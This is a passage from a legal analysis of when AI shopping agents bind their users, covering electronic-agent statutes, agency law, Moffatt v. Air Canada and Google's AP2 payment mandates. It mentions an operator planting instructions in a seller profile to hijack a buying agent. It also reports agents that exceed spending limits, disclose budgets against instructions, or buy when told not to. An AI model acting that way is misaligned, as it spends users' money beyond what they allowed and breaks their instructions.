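The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted two texts on this problem. One is the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention, whose Article 12 resembles section 14 of UETA. Under Article 12, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, remains valid even if nobody reviewed the individual steps. Article 14 covers only input errors that a person makes when dealing with an automated system, so it has much the same gap as UETA's section 10(2).

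The Convention excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not apply to Maya. In a status table of September 1, UNCITRAL (2026) lists Singapore among the parties, but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

UNCITRAL went further in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation. It adopted the model law in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law expressly covers systems that can produce different outputs from the same input, which includes today's AI agents.

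Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system "for that purpose". The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. Most of these factors suggest that the purchase was Maya's, although the provider controls many of the settings. She can't deny that it was hers solely because its outcome was unexpected.

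The guide separates attribution from liability. Attribution links an output to a person rather than to the machine, and the consequences depend on other law. The Model Law also does not affect any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system. Maya could therefore owe Larkfield the price and still seek compensation from the provider.

Article 8 addresses surprises directly, but it's optional, because some of the people who worked on the Model Law thought existing law was sufficient. Its starting point is that people bear the risk of the systems they use in trade. The other party loses the right to rely on an unexpected action only if two conditions hold:

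- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The parties can agree to exclude this rule. The guide applies it to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties, and also to systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. Unlike section 10(2) of UETA, the rule does not require an error by a person.

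| | Can two programs form a contract? | Whose act is it? | What if the output was unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | Yes | The person's, if the program was that person's tool | Other law, unless a rule in section 10 applies |
| E-SIGN | Yes, if the act is attributable | Left to other law | No specific rule |
| UN Convention | Yes | No specific rule | Article 14 covers only a person's input errors |
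| Model Law | Yes | The person who uses the system for that purpose | Optional relief if the other party knew or should have known |

The Model Law has no force until a country adopts it. UNCITRAL's September table has no column for it and so shows no enactments. In June, UNCITRAL (2026) included it in a project to consolidate its texts on electronic commerce. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting contract terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute, which hosts their project, had not approved their May draft.

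### How the rules apply to Maya

Maya wants the original purchase to be a contract, because her agent did what she asked and the refund promise is useful to her only if it binds the operator. UETA helps her because it prevents the operator from arguing that no human at Larkfield agreed to deal with her. Article 8 of the Model Law would be irrelevant, since her agent did nothing unexpected.

For the $340 payment, she would rather have no contract, or one with a lower price. Section 14 does not mention spending limits, so UETA leaves the issue to agency law and the law of mistake. Under article 8, she could argue that she could not reasonably have expected a payment above an explicit limit. But Larkfield could still rely on the order unless it knew or should have known about the limit. Her position would be much stronger if her agent had sent the limit with the order.

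Under section 9 of UETA, the impostor's messages are not acts of the honest translation business, so they do not bind it merely because they carry its name. Maya may have a contract with the impostor, but it is of little use if she cannot find the impostor. UETA itself gives her no way to recover the money.

The operator that planted instructions in its profile has the weakest claim to keep the sale. UETA bases intention on how Maya programmed and used her agent, and the operator interfered with that. This weakens any argument that she must accept the result because she chose to use the software. She could also argue fraud under ordinary contract law. Under article 8, an operator that set out to manipulate her agent could hardly claim to have thought she expected the result.

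She has a much harder case on the misreading. Her agent ordered machine translation, Larkfield delivered it, and the order looked normal. UETA supports a contract on those terms, and article 8 wouldn't change the result if Larkfield had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 8 might change it if her agent had added a note asking for the translator's signature, because Larkfield would then have had reason to notice that the buyer expected something else.

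## When does an AI agent bind the person behind it?

An AI agent's purchase normally binds its user if the user authorized it, led the seller to believe it was authorized, or approved it afterwards. The software's own claims about its authority make no difference. These are the rules for human agents, and lawyers disagree about whether they apply to software. The electronic-agent statutes leave Maya's $340 payment to other law, and the disagreement affects who has to prove what in her case.

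US courts often take the rules of agency law from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law by judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can depart from it because it isn't a statute.

### Can software be an agent in law?

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees to do so. A purchasing manager agrees by taking the job, but Maya's software runs when she starts it, without agreeing to anything.

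The definition also requires two persons. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that companies and governments count as persons, because they can hold rights and owe duties, but animals and objects do not. An official comment to section 1.04 groups programs with objects: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kleinberger likewise writes in a 2011 textbook that a program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

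Kolt (2026) points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology improves. The Restatement also cites only one article for its position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Powell thinks the comment was written with simple automated programs in mind, and Powell would recognize more autonomous systems as persons under agency law. Powell's fallback is a limited liability company with no human members, controlled by software. The company would be the legal agent and, unlike the software, could own money.

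Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and lacks the fear of liability that the law uses to discipline human agents. They prefer to use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. Software's lack of fear is a good reason not to rely on agency law to make it behave. It is a weaker reason to ignore agency law when deciding whether Maya owes Larkfield money, since that is a dispute between two people about which of them should bear a loss.

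Some scholars would therefore borrow agency rules without treating software as a person. Gilbert + Tobin quote Scholz's proposal to treat contracting algorithms as "constructive agents", and contrast it with Oliver's view that no agency is needed. For Oliver, anyone who sets up a program to make contracts has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program accepts. Under this view, courts would not have to ask what a program believed, but they would give little weight to the limit Maya set.

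Kolt suggests that the case for agency law might grow stronger as software becomes more autonomous. But Kolt also quotes Chesterman's serious objection that agency law could release users from liability in exactly the cases where their software was hardest to control, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

In the Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2*, programs on a cryptocurrency platform traded at about 250 times the market rate. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the platform argued that the programs were like legal agents, so whatever they "knew" about the price should count as their users' knowledge. The courts treated the programs as "mere machines" and looked at what the programmer had known. But the courts stressed that these programs were deterministic, meaning they followed fixed rules. That reasoning may not apply to Maya's agent, which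 can respond differently to the same request.

Courts had not applied agency law to autonomous AI by October 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The law firm Gamma Law expects them to rely on "functional attribution" for now, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. Under that approach, the law would treat a payment from an agent's wallet as the user's own if the agent had delegated authority to make it. This doesn't settle whether Maya delegated authority to pay $340.

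### What did Maya authorize?

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Whether software believes anything is debatable, so a court could instead ask how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the instruction. Section 2.02 already uses that test when the agent doesn't know of any special meaning the principal attached to the instruction.

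Under that test, the original $240 purchase was authorized. A careful human assistant could have been deceived by the same profile, and the operator's lie doesn't take away the assistant's authority to buy.

Section 2.02 also covers acts that are "necessary or incidental" to the task, such as sending Larkfield the lease, but it wouldn't cover everything a seller might ask for. In a 2009 case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), Frank Koricic signed his mother's admission papers at a nursing home, including an optional agreement to arbitrate disputes. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the required papers but not the arbitration agreement, because she could be admitted without it. If arbitration were optional at Larkfield, Maya could make the same argument. She would have a harder time if Larkfield sold translations only to customers who agreed to arbitrate.

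Authority to choose a service can include authority to choose an expensive one. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by morning and picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority, since the employer had set no price limit. Maya set a limit of "at most $300," which leaves little to interpret, so her agent had no actual authority to pay $340.

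AI agents may exceed their users' spending limits fairly often. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range.

The agent's authority is less clear if it misread the profile. Maya asked for a certified translator, so an agent that ordered machine translation probably had no authority to do so if the two offers were easy to tell apart. If the profile was confusing enough to mislead a careful person, the agent may have had authority despite the bad result. Instructions planted in a profile cannot enlarge an agent's actual authority, because they don't come from the user.

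### Apparent authority has to come from the user

Under section 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. The rule has a commercial purpose, according to Singapore Law Watch, because if only actual authority counted, businesses would have to investigate every agent's instructions before dealing with it.

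For apparent authority, the belief that an agent may act for a principal must rest at least partly on the principal's own conduct. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a bar manager tells a distributor that she may make agreements for the bar. Her statement alone would not be enough, but the bar also appointed her as manager. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Barnes (2021) quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, the future Supreme Court justice, as saying in 1891 that a principal who employs an agent leads the public to think the agent has certain powers.

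If Maya's agent tells Larkfield, "I am authorized to spend up to $500," that message does not create apparent authority. Neither does a profile in which the agent describes its own powers, unless Maya published or approved it. If such statements were enough, any program could give itself the power to spend its user's money by claiming to have it.

Larkfield would have to rely on what Maya did. She connected a means of payment and let software use it without her review, and Larkfield could argue that this signaled that it had authority to make ordinary purchases. But sellers know from custom roughly what a purchasing manager may buy, and no such custom exists yet for AI shoppers. A wallet containing $2,000 shows that the software can spend that much, but not that Maya agreed to let it. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* similarly distinguishes an authenticated transaction from an authorized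 one.

Still, sellers have always accepted valid payment at the asking price without asking about the customer's private instructions. Larkfield's argument seems fairly strong if the order came through an account that Maya had opened in her own name. It is weaker if Larkfield had advertised $240 and then requested $340, or if it saw nothing but a wallet address. (US card law uses apparent authority in a test of its own, which a later section explains.)

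If Larkfield had only a wallet address, it would not have known that Maya existed, so she could hardly have led it to believe anything. Section 2.06(2) of the Restatement has a separate rule for an undisclosed principal, meaning one whose existence the third party doesn't know about. Such a principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have assumed if the principal had been disclosed. This rule might prevent Maya from relying on her $300 limit.

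Section 2.06 fits software awkwardly because it mentions only undisclosed principals. A seller that knows it is dealing with a program probably also knows that someone is behind it, and Desai and Riedl explain that such a principal is "unidentified" rather than undisclosed. Larkfield might therefore know too little about Maya to claim apparent authority and too much to use section 2.06.

Maya's position is much better if her agent tells Larkfield the limit, because Larkfield could not then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to pay $340. In the study of phone purchases, buying agents routinely revealed their users' budgets even when told not to. Such a disclosure weakens the buyer's bargaining position, but it would help Maya show that Larkfield knew her limit. A signed mandate, covered in the next section, communicates a limit more dependably.

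### Two approaches to the $340 payment

If the software is only Maya's tool, the order is her own act, as if she had clicked the button herself, and she is bound unless she proves a defense, such as mistake. If a court treats the software like a human agent, Larkfield has to prove that the software had authority. In the Koricic case, for instance, the nursing home had to prove the son's authority.

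| | Software as Maya's tool | Software treated like a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $340; Larkfield doesn't know the limit | Maya is bound unless she has a defense | No actual authority; Maya is bound if Larkfield can prove apparent authority or another rule applies |
| Pays $340; Larkfield knows the limit | Maya can argue that Larkfield knew she had not agreed to $340 | Neither actual nor apparent authority |
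| Orders machine translation by mistake | Maya is bound unless she has a defense | Depends on whether the misreading was reasonable and, if not, on apparent authority |
| Reads a warning that Maya never saw | The warning may not count as something she knew | An agent's knowledge normally counts as the principal's |

Agency law is therefore better for Maya on the $340 payment, but it can hurt her on other issues. If the profile had warned that no certified translator worked for Larkfield, the operator could argue that she knew this because her agent had read the profile.

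The two approaches also differ over the extra $40. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorized, a human agent would have to pay the $50 difference. In Maya's case, a human assistant would owe her $40, so Larkfield could keep its full price and Maya would end up paying only the $300 she had allowed. Her software cannot pay the $40, so unless its provider does, either Maya or Larkfield must bear a loss that agency law would normally put on the agent.

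If nothing binds Maya to the purchase, she should in principle get back the whole $340, since she and Larkfield never agreed on $300 either. If she had used the translation, Larkfield could still ask her to pay what it was worth.

### Silence and later approval

Maya can lose her objection by staying silent after the order. Under section 2.05, the rule of estoppel, a person can be liable without having authorized anything. The rule applies if the person carelessly or intentionally caused a seller's mistaken belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it, and the seller justifiably relied on that belief and was worse off as a result. Suppose Maya sees the $340 order on her phone in the morning and realizes that Larkfield is about to hire a translator, but says nothing. If Larkfield pays the translator that afternoon, it has a good claim against her. Estoppel would rarely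 matter when software delivers the work within minutes, because she would have no time to object.

Section 4.01 defines ratification as approving an earlier act, which then takes effect as if the agent had been authorized. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve the act with full knowledge of what happened. But the approval doesn't have to be in words. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Ratification* (1984), someone who knows of the unauthorized obligation and accepts its benefit has ratified it.

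Maya has probably ratified the purchase if she submits the flawless translation to the office after seeing the $340 charge, but she has not if she submits it before learning the price. She also cannot ratify only the first $300, because ratification covers a whole transaction or none of it.

If software cannot be an agent, Maya may be unable to ratify its purchase. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a claim that several companies had ratified another firm's unlawful text-message advertisement. The court held that a company cannot ratify the act of a firm that was not its agent, and a strict reading would apply the same rule to Maya. But courts that refuse to treat the software as an agent will probably treat the purchase as her own act, which she doesn't need to ratify.

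### When does a profile bind the operator?

On the selling side, Maya wants to hold the operator to what its software promised. She hardly needs agency law for the refund promise in Larkfield's card, because UETA already attributes that promise to the operator. The card is also on Larkfield's web domain, where normally only the operator or someone working for it can publish.

She might need to rely on apparent authority if the selling agent promised something that wasn't in the card, such as a free correction within an hour. Larkfield put the software in charge of sales, so a customer could reasonably believe it was allowed to agree to ordinary terms. Hinojosa makes this argument about customer-service chatbots in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The company gives the chatbot its brand and an official role, and the customer has no way to check which promises the company has allowed.

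Hinojosa adds that this would not require treating AI as a legal person. The Restatement's text is mixed on this. Section 2.03 gives apparent authority to "an agent or other actor", which might include software, but section 3.05 says that a "person" may be empowered to affect someone else's legal relations.

The customer's belief must also be reasonable. Hinojosa reports a social media post from February 2026 about a small British business whose chatbot issued an 80% discount code after a customer spent an hour persuading it to create the discount and keep raising it. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business canceled it and refunded the deposit. Someone who spends an hour persuading a chatbot to give such a discount has reason to doubt that the owner would agree to it.

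Gilbert + Tobin mention a more extreme case, in which a car dealer's chatbot accepted an offer of one dollar for a new car and called the deal legally binding. The chatbot's statement adds nothing to its authority, since it is only an agent's claim about its own powers.

When an impostor copies an honest translation business's profile, the business has said nothing to Maya or her agent. Even if the words and logo are identical, her agent's belief comes from the impostor. On these facts alone, the business owes her nothing.

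Carelessness may change this. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, a principal can create ostensible authority, another name for apparent authority, either intentionally or through "want of ordinary care". If the honest business knew that customers were paying the impostor and never warned anyone, Maya could argue ostensible authority or estoppel. Having a profile that was easy to copy shouldn't be enough, because all public profiles are easy to copy.

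The case is harder if an attacker places a false card on the honest business's own domain. Maya's agent would have had good reason to trust the card, and the outcome might depend on how poorly the business had protected its site. An outdated card is an easier case because, under section 3.11, apparent authority continues after actual authority ends, for as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If Larkfield tells its staff to stop giving refunds but leaves the promise online, customers can still rely on it.

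### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within that period.

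Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as if it were a legal person, distinct from the airline, that could be liable for its own answers. In the tribunal's view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

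The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

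*Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports Maya's claim that Larkfield is responsible for its card, even if another page on its website contradicts the refund promise. But the decision is weak authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and "rather superficially analyzed". Sookman (2024), in a piece titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

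The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent or have apparent authority, or whether its promise formed a contract. It also left open whether Air Canada's terms could have excluded liability, because the airline never supplied the relevant ones. Moffatt personally read the chatbot's answer, so a court would still have to decide whether a user can rely on a statement that only the user's software has read. The case did not involve a buying agent, so it doesn't help with the $340 payment.

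### Who owes the warranty of authority?

Under section 6.10, anyone who claims to make a contract for another person implicitly promises the third party that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they are liable even if they acted in good faith, as Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*. In *Agent Liability to Third Party*, Ham adds that the third party doesn't have to prove reliance. If a human assistant had ordered the $340 translation without authority and Maya was not bound, Larkfield could claim its loss from the assistant.

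The warranty is worthless against software with no assets, and it would matter only if Larkfield had not received the money or had to give it back. An impostor that claims to act for the honest translation business would owe Maya the same warranty, but she would have to find the impostor to enforce it.

The provider is the most plausible substitute for the software as legal agent, and Stern and Greenwood suggest that it may fill that role, with the user as principal. This avoids the objection that software is not a person, because a company can consent, own property and be sued. But the provider must have agreed to act on Maya's behalf and under her control, and it will probably reply that it only supplied a tool. To owe Larkfield the warranty, it must also have presented itself as acting for someone else. The argument that the provider is the legal agent is stronger if it runs the AI agent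 on its own servers and places orders in its own name than if it only licenses the software.

If the provider is a legal agent, it has several other obligations:

- **Limits:** Section 8.09 requires it to stay within its authority and follow Maya's lawful instructions, so she could claim for the overspending. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that following the card networks' rules does not protect a platform from customers' claims that it exceeded its delegated authority.
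- **Loyalty:** It must put Maya's interests first. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and picks the dearer one because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.
- **Identity:** If it doesn't tell Larkfield whom it is acting for, it may become a party to the contract itself. Desai and Riedl explain that the third party can't judge the credit of a principal it cannot identify, so the law lets it look to the agent for performance.
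- **Helpers:** Under section 3.15, it is responsible to Maya for anyone it appoints to do part of the job, such as another company that handles the checkout.

The provider may try to exclude many of these duties in its contract with Maya. It could also reduce its risk by sending sellers her $300 limit with every order, which would protect her too. According to Woodward in *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, an agent gives no warranty if it honestly discloses all the facts about its authority and lets the other side judge.

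If Maya had instead run free software on her own computer, there might be no company in the provider's position, and she and Larkfield could then claim only from each other.

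## Does a signed mandate settle what the agent was allowed to do?

A signed mandate can settle how much an agent was allowed to spend, and sometimes which sellers and items it could choose. It can't show that the agent understood the request or that the seller told the truth. It would largely resolve only one of Maya's disputes, the one over the $340 payment.

The main design so far is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The details may still change, since the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard as a foundation for further work. In July, Lumar, which rates websites' readiness for AI agents, knew of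 early pilots but no verified third-party deployment in production.

### Who signs what

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, each purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that move the money. A mandate is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it authorizes one particular purchase. (An earlier version of AP2 had an Intent Mandate for the limits and a Cart Mandate for the final purchase.)

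The buying agent drafts both mandates but cannot approve them for the user. It sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by software without a language model. The user reads the terms there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint.

AP2 allows two kinds of signature at this point. Users can sign with their own key if they have a digital credential from an issuer that the seller and payment companies trust. Otherwise, the provider signs with its key after the user approves. The second method is simpler, but it is weaker evidence if Maya later denies approving anything, because the signature is only the provider's word that she did. The provider may also be the company she wants to claim against.

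If the user is present to approve the final purchase, the seller signs the final checkout, which lists the items and the total. The user then sees it and approves both closed mandates. If the user won't be present, they approve open mandates that contain the limits and the agent's public key. The agent later finds a seller, obtains a signed checkout and signs the closed mandates with its key. The seller and the payment companies receive the relevant open and closed mandates and check that the purchase is within the limits. If their software doesn't recognize a limit, they must treat the check as failed, and can ask the user to return and approve the final purchase.

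Both closed mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the seller's signed checkout. If someone changed $240 to $340 in the checkout, the hash would no longer match. For the same reason, a thief couldn't use the Payment Mandate for a different cart.

The seller then returns a signed Checkout Receipt with an order number or an error. The seller's payment processor returns a Payment Receipt with the result and a payment number. Each receipt contains a hash of the mandate it belongs to, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole purchase.

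### Maya's $300 mandate

Suppose Maya's agent finds Larkfield's certified translation, asks her to approve a purchase within her limit, and completes it after she has left. Her open Payment Mandate might look like this, with notes in parentheses:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 30000
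    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{
        "id": "larkfield",
        "name": "Larkfield Translations",
        "website": "(company website)"
      }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(hash of the open Checkout Mandate)"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the buying agent's public key)" },
  "exp": "(one hour after signing)"
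}
```

The amount is in cents, so 30000 means $300. The matching Checkout Mandate would contain the item:

```json
{
  "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [{
    "id": "line_1",
    "acceptable_items": [
      { "id": "LT-02", "title": "Certified translation" }
    ],
    "quantity": 1
  }]
}
```

If the agent tries to pay $340, the payment should fail. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that supplies Maya's card details, has to compare the amount with the limit before releasing those details. Ordinary software makes this comparison, so an error by the agent about its budget doesn't affect the result.

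However, the $300 limit applies to each payment, not to the agent's total spending. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first purchase was rejected. But it relies mainly on the agent's own software to follow this rule, and payment companies "may" reject duplicates but don't have to.

The word "certified" restricts the agent much less than the limit does. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an item matches if its identifier is on the approved list. Larkfield chose the identifier LT-02, and the title is only a label. The check would succeed even if LT-02 were the unedited output of a translation program.

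AP2 has no standard limit for professional credentials. Developers can add new kinds of limits, but must specify how software evaluates each one. To check that a translator is "certified", the software would need the translator's name and a professional register it could search. A seller whose software didn't support the new limit would have to treat it as not met.

Maya's one-sentence instruction also doesn't fit the format well. If she signs before her agent has searched, she has no identifiers to list. She could sign a mandate with only the $300 limit, but it would cover almost anything that cost less.

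### A mandate as evidence of authority

An agent's actual authority depends on what the user communicated to it, and a mandate is good evidence of that. It has a date and an exact limit, and nobody can change it without being noticed. It may also be the only record that Maya, the seller and the payment companies all accept as genuine.

But the agent wrote the mandate, and the user may have missed a mistake in it. Suppose Maya typed "at most $300", the agent put $400 in the draft, and she approved it without noticing. Because she approved the mandate for outsiders to use, Larkfield could claim apparent authority, at least if it saw the $400. Her typed message would be more useful against the provider than against Larkfield. But the standard mandates have no field for the user's original words, and AP2's designers treat conversations with the agent as private. *Google can track exactly how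 your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) therefore recommends that the provider keep the original request so investigators can compare it with the version the user approved.

Suppose the $340 payment went through despite the $300 limit. Larkfield could not rely on apparent authority if it had seen that limit. But AP2 puts the limit in the Payment Mandate and has the seller check the Checkout Mandate, so Larkfield may never learn of it. Maya could argue that Larkfield's payment processor saw the limit and that the processor's knowledge counts as Larkfield's. Whether it does would depend on what the processor was doing for Larkfield.

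A developer could add a price limit to the Checkout Mandate for users who value the legal protection more than the bargaining power they keep by hiding their budget.

A mandate can also outlast the user's wishes. If Maya changes her mind after ten minutes, a seller that receives the signed mandate may still reasonably rely on it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, and says buying agents should let users manage their active mandates.

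According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the disputed purchase in a card dispute. AP2 describes its records as "supporting evidence" for deciding who is accountable, but a court, a bank or the network's rules determine how much weight they carry.

### Which of Maya's disputes does it decide?

| Dispute | Does the mandate decide it? | What the records can show |
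|---|---|---|
| False promise of certification | No | What Maya approved, and what Larkfield promised if the promise is in its signed checkout |
| $340 payment | Largely | The agent exceeded its limit, and a payment company failed to stop it |
| Impostor | Only if someone has verified the payee on the approved list | Which payee details Maya approved |
| Planted instructions | No | The purchase stayed within the limits, but not why the agent chose the seller |
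| Misread offer | Rarely | Which item the agent ordered, and whether Maya approved that item |

Even for the $340 payment, the mandate doesn't establish who must return the money, but it gives Maya another party she might blame. Without a mandate, she and Larkfield would argue about a limit she had given only to her agent. The mandate lets her also ask why the credential provider released her card details for a payment it should have refused.

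The mandate does little to help Maya against Larkfield's false promise, because her agent stayed within its authority. The seller's signed checkout may be more useful. A sample checkout in AP2's documentation includes a price and a return policy of "30-day returns". If Larkfield's checkout included the words "certified translation" and the refund promise, Maya would have both in the same signed text as the price, which would be better evidence than a profile and a separate payment request. But AP2 doesn't dictate the contents of a checkout, so Larkfield could leave the refund promise out.

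The mandate could even hurt her in the impostor case. If her agent copied the payee's details from the impostor's profile, she approved a payment to the impostor, and the payment companies could show that they followed her signed instructions.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, where planted instructions hijack an agent, and they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. They try to limit the damage so that a hijacked agent can waste no more than the mandate allows. Maya could still lose $300, and to prove the manipulation she would need a saved copy of the profile and the provider's log of what her agent read.

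If the agent misread the offer, the result depends on what Maya saw. If she approved an item called "Machine translation", that would help Larkfield and let the provider argue that she had a chance to catch the mistake. If she approved only a $300 limit, the mandate doesn't record what kind of translation she wanted, and her original message becomes the main evidence.

### What her bank can see

Banks usually have much less evidence than a signed mandate provides. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a discussion at the November conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. A shopping task could also give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. One speaker, a New York enforcement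 attorney, thought AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A signed mandate could supply the proof that such a rule would require.

*Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported a similar complaint in June from two industry leaders, who said banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. A login or card number looks the same whether Maya's agent is spending $240 or $340.

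AP2 would give Maya's bank more information if the bank received the Payment Mandate. The bank would see the $300 limit, the payee and the amount, and could tell that $340 was too much. But the details of the purchase are in the Checkout Mandate, which goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate contains only a hash of the checkout, and the bank can't tell from the hash whether the purchase was for a certified translation. This protects Maya's privacy, but if she complains about the translation, the bank has to get the checkout from her agent or from Larkfield, and AP2 has no standard way to request it.

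### Checking authority before the payment

Luitel criticized AP2 in August for not specifying who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. The specification puts dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. The criticism about loss seems a little unfair, since a technical standard can't bind a court or a bank on who must pay. The gaps in retention and retrieval are more serious. Months after the purchase, Maya may need records that only the provider and Larkfield hold, and AP2 doesn't require either of them to keep those records.

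In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the store that the user approved weeks earlier. The store has a valid order, the provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into a signed list of limits, which the user approves and the store checks before completing the sale. A random reference number would link the records of every company involved. If the agent passed part of the job to another agent, the original limits would still apply. AP2 already does some of this, though it doesn't yet cover delegation between buying agents. The user never signed a mandate, so AP2 would have stopped the shirt purchase if the store had required one, but a store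 that accepts an ordinary login would still have sold the shirt.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, might make such records more common. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying the agents' authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies. NIST's February draft paper on agent identity starts with agents inside organizations and leaves consumer agents such as Maya's for later.

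In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter check. They work for ChainIT, which is developing the system, so the paper is partly a sales document. They argue that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after its user has withdrawn permission. In their design, separate software checks the agent's current authority just before each payment and reserves the money, so that two simultaneous requests can't spend the same budget. The software then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. This would close the gap AP2 leaves around duplicate purchases.

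A person must approve any payment outside the agent's limits. The paper's examples include a new payee and a payment method that can't be reversed. If Maya's agent paid Larkfield in stablecoin, both might apply, and she would have to approve the purchase herself. That may be sensible when buying from a stranger, but it removes much of the convenience of using an agent.

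## What can the buyer claim when the advertised terms were false?

A mandate can show what Maya allowed, but if Larkfield lied, she needs a claim against Larkfield. The simplest is breach of contract. Larkfield promised a full refund if an office rejected the work, and one did. If that promise was part of the contract, she doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. Fraud claims are harder, partly because courts have only begun to decide whether a person can rely on a statement that only a program read.

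### Is a profile an offer?

Courts normally treat an advertisement as an invitation to deal rather than an offer, because otherwise a shop that advertised one bicycle would owe one to every reader who accepted. An advertisement can still be an offer if it is definite and leaves nothing to negotiate.

Whether Larkfield's card is an offer matters if the card says $240 and the payment request says $340. If the card is an offer, Maya's agent may have accepted it by sending the lease, in which case Larkfield must do the work for $240. If the card only invites orders, the payment request is the first offer, and the agent accepted the $340 price by paying.

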